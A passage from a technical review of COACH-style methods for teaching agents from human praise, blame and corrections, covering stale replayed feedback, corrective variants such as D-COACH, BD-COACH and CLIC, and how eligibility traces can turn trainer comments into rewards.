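Trainers commented less as training went on. In the patrol task, they commented more again to correct the Deep COACH agent's lapses, then almost stopped. Arumugam and colleagues take the decline in comments during the goal navigation task as a sign that feedback depends on the agent's policy. But most comments in that task were early criticisms of wrong moves, and a trainer with a fixed standard would also criticise less as mistakes became rarer. Comments to Deep TAMER declined too.

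### When the agent never samples

Arumugam and colleagues describe taking the most probable action as consistent with COACH, but the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues published samples its actions from the policy. Always taking the most probable action undermines the importance ratio. Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The agent takes the first action every time, so its true probability is 1, but the agent records 0.36. The trainer never sees the other two actions, and no weighting can make up for the missing comments on them.

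The ratio comes from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012), which assumes the policy that collected the data gave every action at least some minimum probability. An agent that always takes its most probable action breaks this assumption, because it gives every other action a probability of zero.

If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, that action's advantage is exactly zero, so a trainer whose feedback matched the advantage perfectly would neither praise nor criticise it. Deep COACH can correct a bad habit of this kind only because people also judge actions against the behaviour they want.

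The agent also loses its protection against a misplaced zero, because without comments on other actions, nothing cancels an amount added to every comment. Slight praise for a tolerable action keeps strengthening it, and the agent may never try a better one. The trainer has to make the agent explore by criticizing any action that is not good enough.

As a compromise, the agent could take the most probable action 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. It would record 0.90 or 0.05 as the probability of the action it took, which would make the ratios valid. It would also do something odd about once every ten steps, but it could use a signal such as a light to show the trainer that the move was an experiment.

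### Old comments and a new policy

A stored comment was a judgement of the policy the agent had at the time. When the dog at the three doors had the policy (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the right comment on the middle door was +2.9. After its policy changes to (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), the right comment is −4.6. The middle door has a probability of 0.15 under both policies, so the importance ratio is 1 and replay applies the old +2.9 in full. This strengthens a choice that the trainer would now criticise.

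The method of Degris and colleagues deals with this through a learned critic. Their ratio adjusts for how often each action appears in the data, while the critic keeps estimating values under the current policy. In Deep COACH, the critic is a person, and the buffer holds that person's past feedback, which isn't updated as the policy changes.

The damage may be smaller than the single comment suggests. All three old comments (−1.1, +2.9 and +8.9) are too high by the same 7.5 points, because the dog's average score has risen from 1.1 to 8.6. An equal error in every comment cancels, as any baseline does. The table gives the expected change in each preference when the trained dog learns from different sets of comments, with importance ratios applied:

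| Comments in the buffer | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantages, up to date | −0.43 | −0.69 | +1.12 |
| Exact advantages, old | −0.43 | −0.69 | +1.12 |
| Exact advantages, old, none for the right door | −0.07 | +0.38 | −0.30 |
| Signs only, up to date | −0.08 | −0.24 | +0.32 |
| Signs only, old | −0.095 | +0.015 | +0.08 |

On average, a complete set of old comments with exact sizes is as good as a new set. It is less reliable in practice, because the early dog chose the right door only once in 20 attempts and each old comment on that door counts 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times. If the buffer contains no such comment, replay pushes the trained dog away from the kennel and towards the garden.

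Deep COACH does not meet the conditions for this cancellation. Its comments are only +1 or −1, and the last row shows that old signs push the middle door slightly up when it should go down. Its agent also does not sample, so some actions can be missing from the buffer entirely, as in the third row.

Tasks with several decisions add another error, because an action's own value changes as the agent improves. As with the door to the corridor, this error affects only one action and does not cancel.

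Some comments keep the right sign however old they are. The agent's average score always lies between the values of its worst and best actions, so as long as those values stay the same, criticism of the worst action and praise for the best remain correct. Only comments on the actions in between can change sign. The Minecraft tasks had three actions, and in many positions one was plainly right, so reusing old comments may have done less harm there than it would in most tasks.

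The researchers put no limit on the size of the buffer, which gives early comments the most influence. If 100 comments arrived at an even rate over 500 steps, the agent would draw the first about 410 times and the ninetieth about nine times. If the buffer held 20 praises for a half-good action, a trainer who now wanted to discourage that action would have to scold the agent for it about 20 times before the stored comments balanced, assuming the ratios were similar. Stale comments could also have contributed to the late lapses in the patrol task, when the trainer said little and the agent was learning mostly from its buffer, but the experiments did not test this.

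### Remedies and what they cost

Most later research on stale feedback concerns language models or other kinds of human feedback, so it gives only indirect guidance for COACH. The closest parallel is GRPO, which has a language model write several answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, stored answers with their original advantages and reused them later. An automatic checker scored the answers, so no human comments were involved.

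**Discarding by age.** Yoo and colleagues compared age limits in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests and how often at least one of several attempts was correct.

| Oldest answer reused | Average accuracy | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 15.75% | 27.64% |
| 1 training step | 16.49% | 29.59% |
| 10 training steps | 16.58% | 32.35% |
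| 60 training steps | 15.28% | 26.66% |

A moderate age limit on reused answers worked best, and reusing answers up to 60 steps old was worse than no reuse. These are single runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Importance ratios close to 1 did not mean that old data were safe to use. Even with the 60-step limit, over 99% of these ratios, which the method calculates for each word fragment, stayed between 0.8 and 1.28.

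The limit of ten steps does not carry over to a robot, whose policy may change much more or much less per step. A small buffer also throws away comments that are still right. Without old scoldings for going into the street, a network can forget to avoid the street while it learns something else. *Corrective COACH* uses buffers too, and in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) simulated teachers got much better results with a buffer than without one. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Action Labels to Sets* that stored corrections go out of date in their own way.

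**Discarding by change in the policy.** Age is only a rough measure of staleness, because a ten-minute-old comment is still valid if the policy has not changed since. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) therefore filters stored language-model answers by how far the policy has moved rather than by age, though older answers failed its test more often. For COACH, the agent would have to store the probabilities of all the actions, not just the one it took. For example, the middle door's probability is the same before and after training, but those of the other two doors each change by 0.75.

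This test needs adjusting for an agent that always takes its most probable action. A change in action probabilities from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) is tiny, but the trainer sees the agent take a different action. For Deep COACH, a better test is whether the most probable action in the stored state is still the same. That test would miss changes in what the agent does afterwards, so a designer should also compare the agent's choices in the states that follow.

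**Giving old comments less weight.** *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) reduces the weight of older human preferences when training language models. With simulated preferences that drifted gradually, this improved the accuracy of the learned preferences by nearly 10%, and it did no harm when preferences were stable. In Deep COACH, each window's weight could halve after a fixed number of updates. This is less drastic than deleting old comments, but it would also weaken a scolding for running into the street. A designer could exempt comments on actions that are always dangerous.

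Yoo and colleagues kept every new answer in each update and added old ones. They also tried drawing new and old answers from one pool, as Deep COACH does. In their largest main test, which used a 4-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy to 23.54%, compared with 26.71% without reuse. Deep COACH could include the newest window in every batch for a while after a comment. This would add almost no computation and make the agent respond sooner, though the old windows would still be stale.

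**Storing comparisons.** If a trainer gave +2.9 to one door and +8.9 to another under the same policy, the second door is better, and it stays better as the dog's average score rises. Ji and Chen use this idea to turn each short run of ten ratings into 45 comparisons, ignoring differences smaller than 5% of the rating range. But most of their comparisons are between different situations, and what the agent usually achieves may also differ between them. They also use the comparisons to train a reward model, which brings back the risk of positive reward cycles.

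The most direct remedy for outdated feedback is to ask the trainer for a new judgement. *CueLearner* (2025) describes collecting new feedback each time the agent's actions have improved, because the earlier feedback covers only what the original policy did. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that methods for choosing what to ask people about often pick behaviour the current policy would rarely produce, and recommends asking about recent behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) selects from the 50 most recent runs and asks more often early in training, when the agent is changing fastest.

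Asking the trainer again takes time that replay was supposed to save. At the rate of the Minecraft sessions, reviewing 20 old windows would take two or three minutes. The trainer would also need to know how the agent behaves now, and a clip from the first week shows only what it did then. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether people can tell that their feedback improved a policy. Showing the old clip beside the agent's current choice in the same situation would let the trainer make the comparison that the update requires. The agent could limit these requests to windows where its most probable action has changed since the comment, because those comments are the most likely to be wrong.

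## Taking corrections instead of praise and blame

Suppose a small robot car drives straight on where the road bends. If the trainer says "bad", the car learns that going straight was a mistake but not which way it should have turned, whereas "more left" gives it both pieces of information. Corrective COACH, the other method with the COACH acronym, learns from corrections like this, and so do several newer methods. With corrections, the trainer can point to a better action before the agent has tried it. But stored corrections also go out of date, and much of the research since 2018 has tried to solve this.

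### What a correction refers to

"More left" is relative to the angle the car is already steering at, which its current policy determines. It is therefore reasonable to class corrections as policy feedback, as Akalin and Loutfi do. López Bosque (2021), in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments*, also calls corrections policy dependent, because the trainer responds to what the policy is doing.

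There is a good case for the opposite view, that a correction is a partial label for the right action and does not judge the policy as a whole. Suppose the car should steer 20° to the left at the bend. If it steers at 0° instead, "more left" is the right correction whether it goes straight on every lap or on one lap in a hundred. By contrast, the right comment on the dog taking the long way round the flower bed depended on what else the dog usually did.

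The mathematics supports this view. *CueLearner* defines the ideal correction h as the direction in which the action value rises fastest:

h = ∇ₐQ(s, a) / ‖∇ₐQ(s, a)‖

If the action is already optimal, the correction h is zero. In MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH, a comment estimates the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so its slope with respect to the action is zero and it drops out of the correction. The trainer can therefore correct an action without knowing how well the agent usually does. The policy can still matter indirectly, because Q includes the rewards from the agent's later actions, and the best action now may change if that later behaviour does.

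Because of this difference, an agent can usually store a correction such as "more left" without a record of its policy at the time. Unlike "good", the correction usually stays true after the policy changes, as long as the agent remembers the angle it referred to.

### The Corrective COACH update

*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* describes the original algorithm. For each dimension of the action, such as steering or speed, the trainer can send +1 for "more", −1 for "less" or nothing. The agent then calculates a corrected action:

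corrected action = action taken + e × h

Here h is the trainer's signal and e is a step size the designer chooses. The agent moves its policy towards the corrected action, as in ordinary regression, and needs no reward or estimate of how good the action was.

A signal of +1 or −1 gives a direction but no distance, and a step that suits an untrained car is too long for one that is nearly right. Corrective COACH therefore also learns a model, H(s), that predicts the trainer's signal in each state from past ones. In the simplest case, where a single feature with the value 1 describes the bend, each remark changes the prediction by

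H ← H + β(h − H)

and the policy then moves a fraction |H| of the way to the corrected action. If the trainer keeps giving the same signal, H approaches +1 or −1 and the steps get longer. If the signals alternate, H stays near zero and the steps are short.

The table follows the car through five remarks, with left as +1, e = 10°, β = 0.3 and a target of 20°.

| Angle before | Remark | H after the remark | Change in angle | Angle after |
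|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | More left | 0.30 | +3.0° | 3.0° |
| 3.0° | More left | 0.51 | +5.1° | 8.1° |
| 8.1° | More left | 0.66 | +6.6° | 14.7° |
| 14.7° | More left | 0.76 | +7.6° | 22.3° |
| 22.3° | More right | 0.23 | −2.3° | 19.9° |

The fourth "more left" is as accurate as the first, since the car is still 5.3° short of the target. But three identical remarks have raised H, and the resulting step of 7.6° overshoots. When the trainer says "more right", H drops because the remark contradicts the earlier ones, and the short step back leaves the car almost at the target. With a constant step of 7.6°, the car would have returned to 14.7° and then swung between the two angles for as long as the trainer kept correcting it.

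### Stored corrections that mislead

*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* introduced D-COACH, which uses a neural network as the policy and replaces the model H with a replay buffer of corrected actions. The network learns from each new correction, then from a random batch of old ones, so every correction takes effect immediately, unlike new comments in Deep COACH.

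In simulations, agents with a buffer learned more from corrections that were wrong 20% of the time than agents without one did from perfect corrections. An experienced trainer spent about 75 minutes teaching D-COACH to play Car Racing, a top-down driving game. D-COACH then averaged 903 over 20 evaluations, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method of the time, had scored 343.

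In 2019 the same team removed the need to record demonstrations beforehand to train the image encoder. The new version trains the encoder during the session and stops updating it whenever its reconstructions of the images are good enough. With ten trainers aged 20 to 27, this cut the human time needed by about 45% in Car Racing and by more than 80% in a simulated road-following task. An experienced trainer taught a real wheeled robot to follow the road in six minutes.

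D-COACH's weakness is that it stores the corrected action without the direction of the correction or the original action. Suppose each correction is 5° and the network learns each corrected angle completely before the next remark. Four remarks of "more left" move the steering from 0° to 5°, 10°, 15° and then 20°, the correct angle. The buffer now holds all four angles as targets for the same bend. If the network fits them by least squares with equal weight, it steers at their average, 12.5°, so the earlier "more left" corrections pull the steering back to the right and the car runs wide again.

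Storing the direction alone would not help. If the car replayed "more left" from its current angle of 20°, it would steer to 25° and overshoot.

D-COACH limits the damage by keeping only recent corrections in its buffer, 200 in Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 1,000 in Car Racing. If the car kept only the last two angles, it would steer at 17.5°. The drawback, as López Bosque explains, is that the agent forgets. After 1,000 corrections on straight roads, the buffer would contain nothing about the bend.

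### A model of the corrector

López Bosque's method, BD-COACH, stores each of the trainer's corrections with the state and action it was given for. It uses this data to train a second network that predicts how the trainer would correct any action in any state. To learn from an old situation, the agent computes the action its current policy would take there, uses the second network to predict the correction, and adjusts the policy to match. A remark about 0° no longer conflicts with one about 25°, because they concern different actions.

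The predictions are poor at first. BD-COACH also stores nothing when the trainer is silent, so its model is trained only on actions that the trainer wanted to change. After four remarks of "more left", the model has no data showing that 20° is right and may well predict "more left" there too. The car would then overshoot until the trainer said "more right".

López Bosque compared D-COACH and BD-COACH on three simulated robot-arm tasks (sliding a puck, opening a drawer and pressing a button) with a programmed trainer and 20 training runs per setting. On the puck task, D-COACH did worst with the smallest step size, which makes sense because smaller steps require more corrections and leave more outdated targets in the buffer. BD-COACH reached almost 100% success with all three step sizes.

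The test of buffer size gives weaker support to the idea that old corrections were the main problem. D-COACH kept 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 corrections, and the largest buffer held roughly all the trainer's corrections. If outdated targets caused most of the harm, this buffer should have performed much worse than the others. It did only slightly worse than the smallest one on the puck task and made no visible difference on the button task. BD-COACH had a clearer advantage when the robot received the absolute positions of its hand, the object and the goal instead of the distances between them, which made the tasks harder. Success fell by about 20 percentage points with D-COACH, but by only about 5 with BD-COACH on the puck and drawer tasks.

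### From a target to a set of acceptable actions

CLIC, Li and colleagues' method, also keeps the original action, but it does not need a model of the trainer. It drops the assumption that the agent should copy the corrected action. The simplest version assumes only that the right action is closer to the corrected action than to the original one.

On the bend, the correction from 0° to 5° now means "left of 2.5°". The next three mean left of 7.5°, 12.5° and 17.5°. All four are consistent with 20°, so the agent can keep them indefinitely. If the car overshoots to 25° and the trainer says "more right", the corrected angle is 20°, and this correction means right of 22.5°. The five corrections place the correct angle between 17.5° and 22.5°.

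With several action dimensions, a single correction of this kind rules out only half of all possible actions. Li and colleagues therefore accept only the actions within a cone around the trainer's direction. A wider cone tolerates a less accurate direction but rules out fewer bad actions. If the trainer takes over the robot and demonstrates an action, CLIC can instead accept a ball of actions around it.

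To learn from a stored correction, the agent samples possible actions and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the set. It multiplies these scores by the probabilities under its current policy, then trains the policy towards the result. Actions outside the set become less likely, while the relative probabilities of those inside stay roughly the same. Keeping these relative probabilities matters because the set also contains bad actions, and treating every action in it as equally good gave much worse results.

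Li and colleagues prove that, in a single state with one connected region of good actions, the overlap of the sets shrinks until only good actions remain. The proof has three conditions:

- The agent must keep some chance of choosing actions from the current overlap.
- The trainer must have some chance of correcting any bad action.
- Every set must contain at least one good action.

A trainer can easily break the last condition near the target. If the car steers at 18° and the trainer says "more left", the corrected angle is 23° and the limit is 20.5°, which rules out the right answer. Unlike a person with a joystick, the simulated trainer in Li and colleagues' experiments could not make this mistake, because it gave a correction only when the agent's action was more than 0.2 units from its own, and each correction moved the action by exactly 0.2.

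The simulations covered four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can to a bin, and lifting an object with two arms. The table gives success rates when the trainer supplied only directions. Diffusion Policy is a strong imitation-learning method that treats each corrected action as an exact target.

| Task | CLIC-Half | CLIC-Explicit | BD-COACH | Diffusion Policy |
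|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the T | 85.3% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 6.0% |
| Square nut | 94.0% | 6.5% | 24.3% | 0% |
| Pick up the can | 98.3% | 89.0% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Two-arm lift | 95.5% | 92.0% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Average | 93.3% | 65.2% | 39.3% | 1.5% |

CLIC-Half uses an energy-based network, which can represent several separate good actions in one state. CLIC-Explicit and BD-COACH use a simpler network that outputs one preferred action, so comparing them is the fairest test of how they use corrections. CLIC-Explicit does much better on three tasks but worse on the square nut, which has more than one good solution. Much of CLIC-Half's lead therefore seems to come from its more flexible policy. That policy is also slower, taking about 29 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 1 millisecond for CLIC-Explicit. This is barely fast enough for a robot like the TurtleBot, which acts every 33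 milliseconds.

When the simulated trainer demonstrated exact actions instead, Diffusion Policy averaged 96.0% and CLIC-Half 95.4%, so accepting a set of actions instead of a single one lowered the average by only 0.6 percentage points. With random errors added to the demonstrations, CLIC-Half fell to 90.6% and Diffusion Policy to 34.0%.

Li and colleagues also trained a real robot arm. In one task, it had to catch a ball swinging on a string. The ball moved too fast for a person to demonstrate a catch with the available controls, but the trainer could correct the arm and the gripper separately. After 74 minutes of training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always by the second. In a pouring task with marbles in place of liquid, the trainer took over the arm for the first 16 episodes, then switched to directions for fine adjustments. Success rose from 60%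 in episode 26 to 90% by episode 41. These tasks show that people can use the method, but the researchers did not compare it with other methods on either task.

### Corrections as a guide for exploration

*CueLearner* uses corrections alongside an ordinary reward. Like BD-COACH, it trains a network to predict the trainer's correction for a given state and action, but it keeps this network separate from the policy. The network corrects the agent's proposed action, then keeps correcting the result until the changes become very small or a set limit stops them. The trainer can also mark an action as already optimal, which gives the network the examples of good actions that BD-COACH lacks.

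The method's first use is to help an agent find rewards it would rarely reach by chance. The trainer comments on random actions, and the correction network then guides the agent in every second episode early in training. Rewards still determine what the agent finally learns, so a mistaken correction can waste time without permanently changing the agent's behaviour.

The researchers tested this on a billiards game that gave a reward only for pocketing a ball, and on a simulated four-legged robot that received rewards only for reaching a goal or colliding. Programs supplied most of the feedback, and each result is an average over five runs. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut training steps by about a third. The four-legged robot learned effectively with 350 to 500 corrections, while standard reinforcement learning without guidance failed.

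Learning from right-or-wrong labels took five times as many labels as learning from corrections in billiards, and almost ten times as many in navigation. This shows how much information a direction adds, but not how corrections compare with MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH, because the labels were correctness feedback, marking an action as right if it was within a fixed angle of the best one. Learning from demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels in navigation, where simply walking towards the goal worked about as well. In billiards, corrections did as well as demonstrations or slightly better.

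The second use is to adjust a policy after training. The researchers rotated the walking robot's distance sensor by 15°, which reduced its success rate from 93% to 72%. After 500 corrections, the rate rose to 82%. In another test, about 500 corrections taught the robot to pass obstacles on a preferred side 96% of the time, up from 48%, without lowering its success rate.

The method did not work for larger changes. In a building with doorways and narrow corridors, the original policy succeeded 68% of the time. Allowing corrections of up to 60° lowered this to 65%, and allowing up to 180° lowered it to 61%, with collisions rising from 4% to 21%. A route planner that could make corrections of up to 180° reached 93%, so better actions existed but the network had not learned to find them.

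In the one experiment with human feedback, the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, choosing "clockwise", "counterclockwise" or "already optimal" for each. The resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions, although they report this only as an observation.

### When a direction is the better comment

Corrections work best when actions lie on a scale and the trainer can see which way to move along it. Steering, speed and the position of a robot's hand are examples. In such tasks an agent can always take its most probable action, as Deep COACH's agent does, and still learn about alternatives from the corrections.

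Corrections don't suit a choice between unrelated options, such as the dog's three doors or the TurtleBot's five separate actions, because the trainer can't ask for "more" or "less" of an option. They are also harder to give than praise and blame, because the trainer has to know which control to move and in which direction. This gets harder with more controls. In the two-arm lifting task, an action has 14 dimensions, and the simulated trainer gave a precise direction in all of them. In a more realistic test, the trainer could demonstrate with only one arm at a time, and CLIC-Half still succeeded 99% of the time.

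Corrections are also harder to learn from when there are good actions on both sides of a bad one. For example, a car can pass an obstacle by steering 20° left or 20° right. If the trainer corrects it to the left on one lap and to the right on another, a D-COACH policy that averages the targets may drive straight into the obstacle. The trainer has to correct to the same side every time, or the designer has to use a policy that can represent both options, as CLIC-Half does.

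Reaction time matters for corrections as it does for praise. The published version of D-COACH applies each correction to the action taken at the time step when the correction arrives. Car Racing ran at 20.5 frames per second, so at normal human reaction times a correction arrives 4 to 16 frames late. This does little harm on a long bend, where neighbouring frames need similar steering, but it could do more after a sudden swerve. A designer should therefore add a delay setting like the one in Real-time COACH.

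A trainer who can only correct also cannot tell the agent that it got something right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because CLIC learns only from errors, it may improve little if the agent starts out performing well. They suggest adding evaluative feedback to strengthen successful behaviour. On the bend, the trainer could use arrow keys to bring the car to 20° and a "good" button to keep it there.

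## When the trainer comments in another way than the method expects

Someone pressing "good" and "bad" buttons rarely knows which learning rule will use the presses. One trainer might press only when the dog reaches the gate, which suits ordinary reinforcement learning. Another might mark every step as right or wrong, which suits TAMER, and a third might compare each step with the dog's habits, which suits COACH. The designer usually has to choose a method before knowing how the trainer will comment. With COACH, the effect of a mismatch depends mostly on λ, the setting that determines how far back in time a comment applies.

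### Three learners and three kinds of comment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested mismatches in a simulation, with a program in place of the trainer. Their grid was 8 squares wide and 5 high. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other corner on the same side, and the six squares between them were off limits. Walking straight there takes seven steps and crosses all six, while the shortest permitted route takes nine. The program gave one of three kinds of feedback:

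- **Task rewards:** +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden square and 0 for everything else.
- **Action feedback:** the same +5 and −1, plus +1 for any action that matched an optimal policy. This is close to correctness feedback.
- **Advantage feedback:** the exact advantage of each action under the learner's current policy, calculated from the task rewards.

Each kind of feedback suited one of the three learners. Q-learning estimates the total future reward of every action, and used a discount factor of 0.99. The simplified TAMER took a random action 20% of the time and the highest-scoring action otherwise. COACH used λ = 0, so each comment affected only the latest action. The researchers ran every combination of feedback and learner 99 times and stopped any episode that reached 1,000 steps.

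| Learner | Task rewards | Action feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned | Avoided the goal | Mostly floundered, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Learned, slightly better than COACH | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved |
| COACH, λ = 0 | Poor | Learned | Best of the three |

TAMER and COACH had the same difficulty with task rewards. Both could learn to stay off the forbidden squares and to take the last step into the goal, but on most of the permitted route every action earned 0, so the rewards gave them no basis for choosing a direction. Raising λ to 0.9 was enough for COACH to learn reasonable behaviour.

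Q-learning failed with action feedback because of a positive reward cycle. One step from the goal, the agent could finish for 5 points. It could also step back for nothing, step forward for 1 point, and repeat this forever, which is worth about 49.7 points at a discount of 0.99. The reward for finishing would have had to be about ten times larger to break the loop.

The failures under advantage feedback are harder to explain. Q-learning treats each comment as a fixed reward, but an action's advantage changes when the policy changes. TAMER's failures cannot come from the fault that made the TurtleBot drop an action after faint praise, because the simplified version does not have that fault. The 29% is therefore weak evidence of how the full version would perform.

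The researchers measured the median number of steps to the goal, an odd choice for this task because a learner that walked straight over the forbidden squares would take 7 steps and score better than one that obeyed the rules and took 9. The measure does show which learners failed to reach the goal, and those failures are the main result.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH learns robustly from several kinds of feedback. But it needed λ = 0.9 to learn from task rewards, and they report results for the other two kinds only with λ = 0. The simulation therefore doesn't show that any single value of λ works for all three.

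### How a longer trace turns comments into rewards

An eligibility trace spreads each comment over several decisions, so each decision also gets credit from several comments. If the trainer comments f₀ on a decision and f₁, f₂ and so on at the following steps, the decision's total credit is

f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …

As long as the policy changes little in the meantime, this is the formula for the return, with comments in place of rewards and λ in place of the discount factor γ. When λ = 0, the agent treats each comment as a judgement of one action, but when λ is near 1, it learns to collect as much praise as possible over time, which is the reading of comments that COACH was meant to avoid. A long trace can therefore make the agent treat comments as rewards without any change to the update rule. Bahrpeyma calls the recognition that human feedback is not a task reward the central theoretical contribution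 of this family of methods.

A trainer who rewards only results needs an agent that adds up comments. On the nine-step route, λ = 0.9 gives the first step 0.9⁸ = 43% of the credit for reaching the goal, whereas λ = 0 gives it none.

A trainer who marks each action as right or wrong can teach the dog to avoid the goal, if the dog treats the marks as rewards to maximize. Suppose every correct step earns 1, every wrong step earns 0, and the comments stop when the dog reaches the goal. One step away, the dog can finish for 1 point, or turn back and pace forever for λ + λ³ + λ⁵ + … = λ / (1 − λ²), where λ is the discount factor. Pacing earns more than finishing when λ is above about 0.62.

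| λ | Credit for finishing | Credit for turning back and pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.618 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 |

Above λ = 0.618, pacing scores higher than finishing. A bonus of 5 for the final step raises this limit to about 0.905. The setting that let COACH cope with sparse task rewards would therefore have been only just safe with action feedback.

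These limits assume a comment at every step. A TurtleBot trainer who presses a button once a second comments on every thirtieth step, so the trace decays by a factor of λ³⁰ between comments. For the short trace this is 0.95³⁰ = 0.21, so routine comments barely add up. For the long trace it is 0.9999³⁰ = 0.997, so they add up almost in full. A trainer who pressed +4 after every good movement would then in effect be giving the robot a reward, and might teach it to keep collecting reward rather than finish the task.

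Exact advantages avoid this problem at any trace length. Because advantages average zero in every state, comments on the dog's later steps add nothing to a decision's expected credit, so the average update is the same as with λ = 0. The long trace only adds noise. If comments vary equally in all states, it multiplies the variance of a decision's credit by 1 / (1 − λ²), which is 5.3 for λ = 0.9 and 10.3 for λ = 0.95.

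Small departures from exact advantages matter much more with a long trace. With λ = 0, a trainer who adds 0.5 to every comment does no harm, because the addition cancels out. With λ = 0.95, the same habit makes an endless episode worth 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 extra points, so the agent has a reason not to finish. People have similarly kept praising virtual dogs that had behaved perfectly for a week. A trainer who is always slightly too harsh creates the opposite incentive, so the agent may try to end the episode quickly, even by failing.

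*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) studies a closely related problem. Its advantage compares an action with the best possible policy instead of the agent's current one, so the best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less. Adding up these scores is harmless because the highest possible total is 0 and only the best actions reach it. But estimated scores contain errors, so the best action may score slightly above or below 0.

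The researchers learned these scores from simulated preferences in 90 small grid tasks. They compared an agent that added up the scores with one that took the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and loops predicted which agent did better in 73 of those. When some loop had a positive total, the agent that added up scores avoided ending the episode. When every loop had a negative total, it ended the episode, even in tasks where it should have kept going. These were errors in a learned model, but a trainer who sets zero in the wrong place would have the same effect.

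### Episodic COACH

Shah and colleagues wanted one method that would work whichever kind of feedback the trainer chose. Their episodic COACH, or E-COACH, makes three changes to the original:

- It resets the trace to zero at the start of every episode.
- It does not let the trace decay, which amounts to λ = 1.
- It multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began.

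At each step the agent adds the gradient for its latest decision to the trace, e ← e + ∇log π(s, a), and then changes its parameters by α × γᵗ × f × e. Over a whole episode, the decision at step t gets a credit of

γᵗ × (f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …)

where f₀ is the comment on that decision and the later terms are the comments that follow. The bracket is the return. The γᵗ in front gives less weight to decisions made late in the episode, as the policy gradient theorem requires. E-COACH therefore has the same expected update as REINFORCE, a standard method that waits for an episode to end and then weights each decision by the rewards that followed it.

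Shah and colleagues use a task with five states to show why discounting matters. The agent starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 points and then nothing. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better if γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is better. An agent that ignores the discount would value left at 14 and wrongly choose it.

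Shah and colleagues write that the original COACH behaves as though γ were 1. In this task, that is true only if λ is also 1. With λ = 0.5, the trace gives left a credit of 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and COACH correctly goes right. With λ = 0, it always goes right, which is wrong whenever γ is above 0.6. The five-state case is better evidence for matching λ to γ than for replacing COACH. The correct choice also depends on whether the trainer really prefers 10 points now to 14 points over two steps. Many would not, and for them going left is correct.

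A matching λ does not replace the γᵗ in front of the bracket. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, studied updates that leave this factor out, as COACH does when trainers give it advantages that already include discounting. They prove that such an update need not be the gradient of any function, and it can lead to the worst possible policy.

Their example has one parameter that controls the agent's choice in every state, so the agent must adopt the same habit everywhere. The good habit earns 1 point at the first step and 98 more over the next two, and the bad habit loses the same amounts. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward should count, and that reward is 2 points higher for the good habit. At the second step, the immediate reward is 4 points higher for the bad habit. The missing factor would have given this second comparison a weight of zero. Without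 it, the 4-point difference outweighs the 2-point difference, and the agent settles on the bad habit, which is worst whether one counts only the first reward or all three.

This can happen only when different states share parameters. If the agent has separate preferences for each state, leaving out γᵗ changes how fast it learns in each one but not in which direction. Most robots do share parameters across states, but the example uses an extreme discount factor of 0 and does not show how often the fault would appear at 0.99.

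The weight γᵗ that makes E-COACH correct also makes it learn little from comments given late in a long episode. With γ = 0.99, the weight halves every 69 steps, or every 2.3 seconds on the TurtleBot. A comment given ten seconds into an episode would have about 5% of the effect it would have at the start, and one given after a minute would have practically none. The method suits short episodes with a clear beginning, like a walk across a small grid. A trainer who wants to correct a robot continuously would need to restart the episode often or use a γ very close to 1.

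### How far the three proofs go

Shah and colleagues present a convergence result for each kind of feedback. When the trainer gives task rewards, E-COACH matches REINFORCE, so on average it follows the policy gradient and approaches a local optimum or a saddle point. Shah and colleagues point out that people seldom give feedback this way, judging by Ho and colleagues' experiments with virtual dogs.

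For **advantage feedback**, every term in the bracket except the first averages to zero, which leaves the ordinary policy gradient. This result is as strong as the one for task rewards, but it requires the trainer's comments to track every change in the policy exactly.

Both arguments require the policy to stay fixed during an episode, but the published algorithm updates it after every comment. They are exact only if the agent delays its updates until the episode ends, although the difference is slight when the learning rate is small. Delaying the updates would mean that the trainer could not see the effect of a comment until the next episode.

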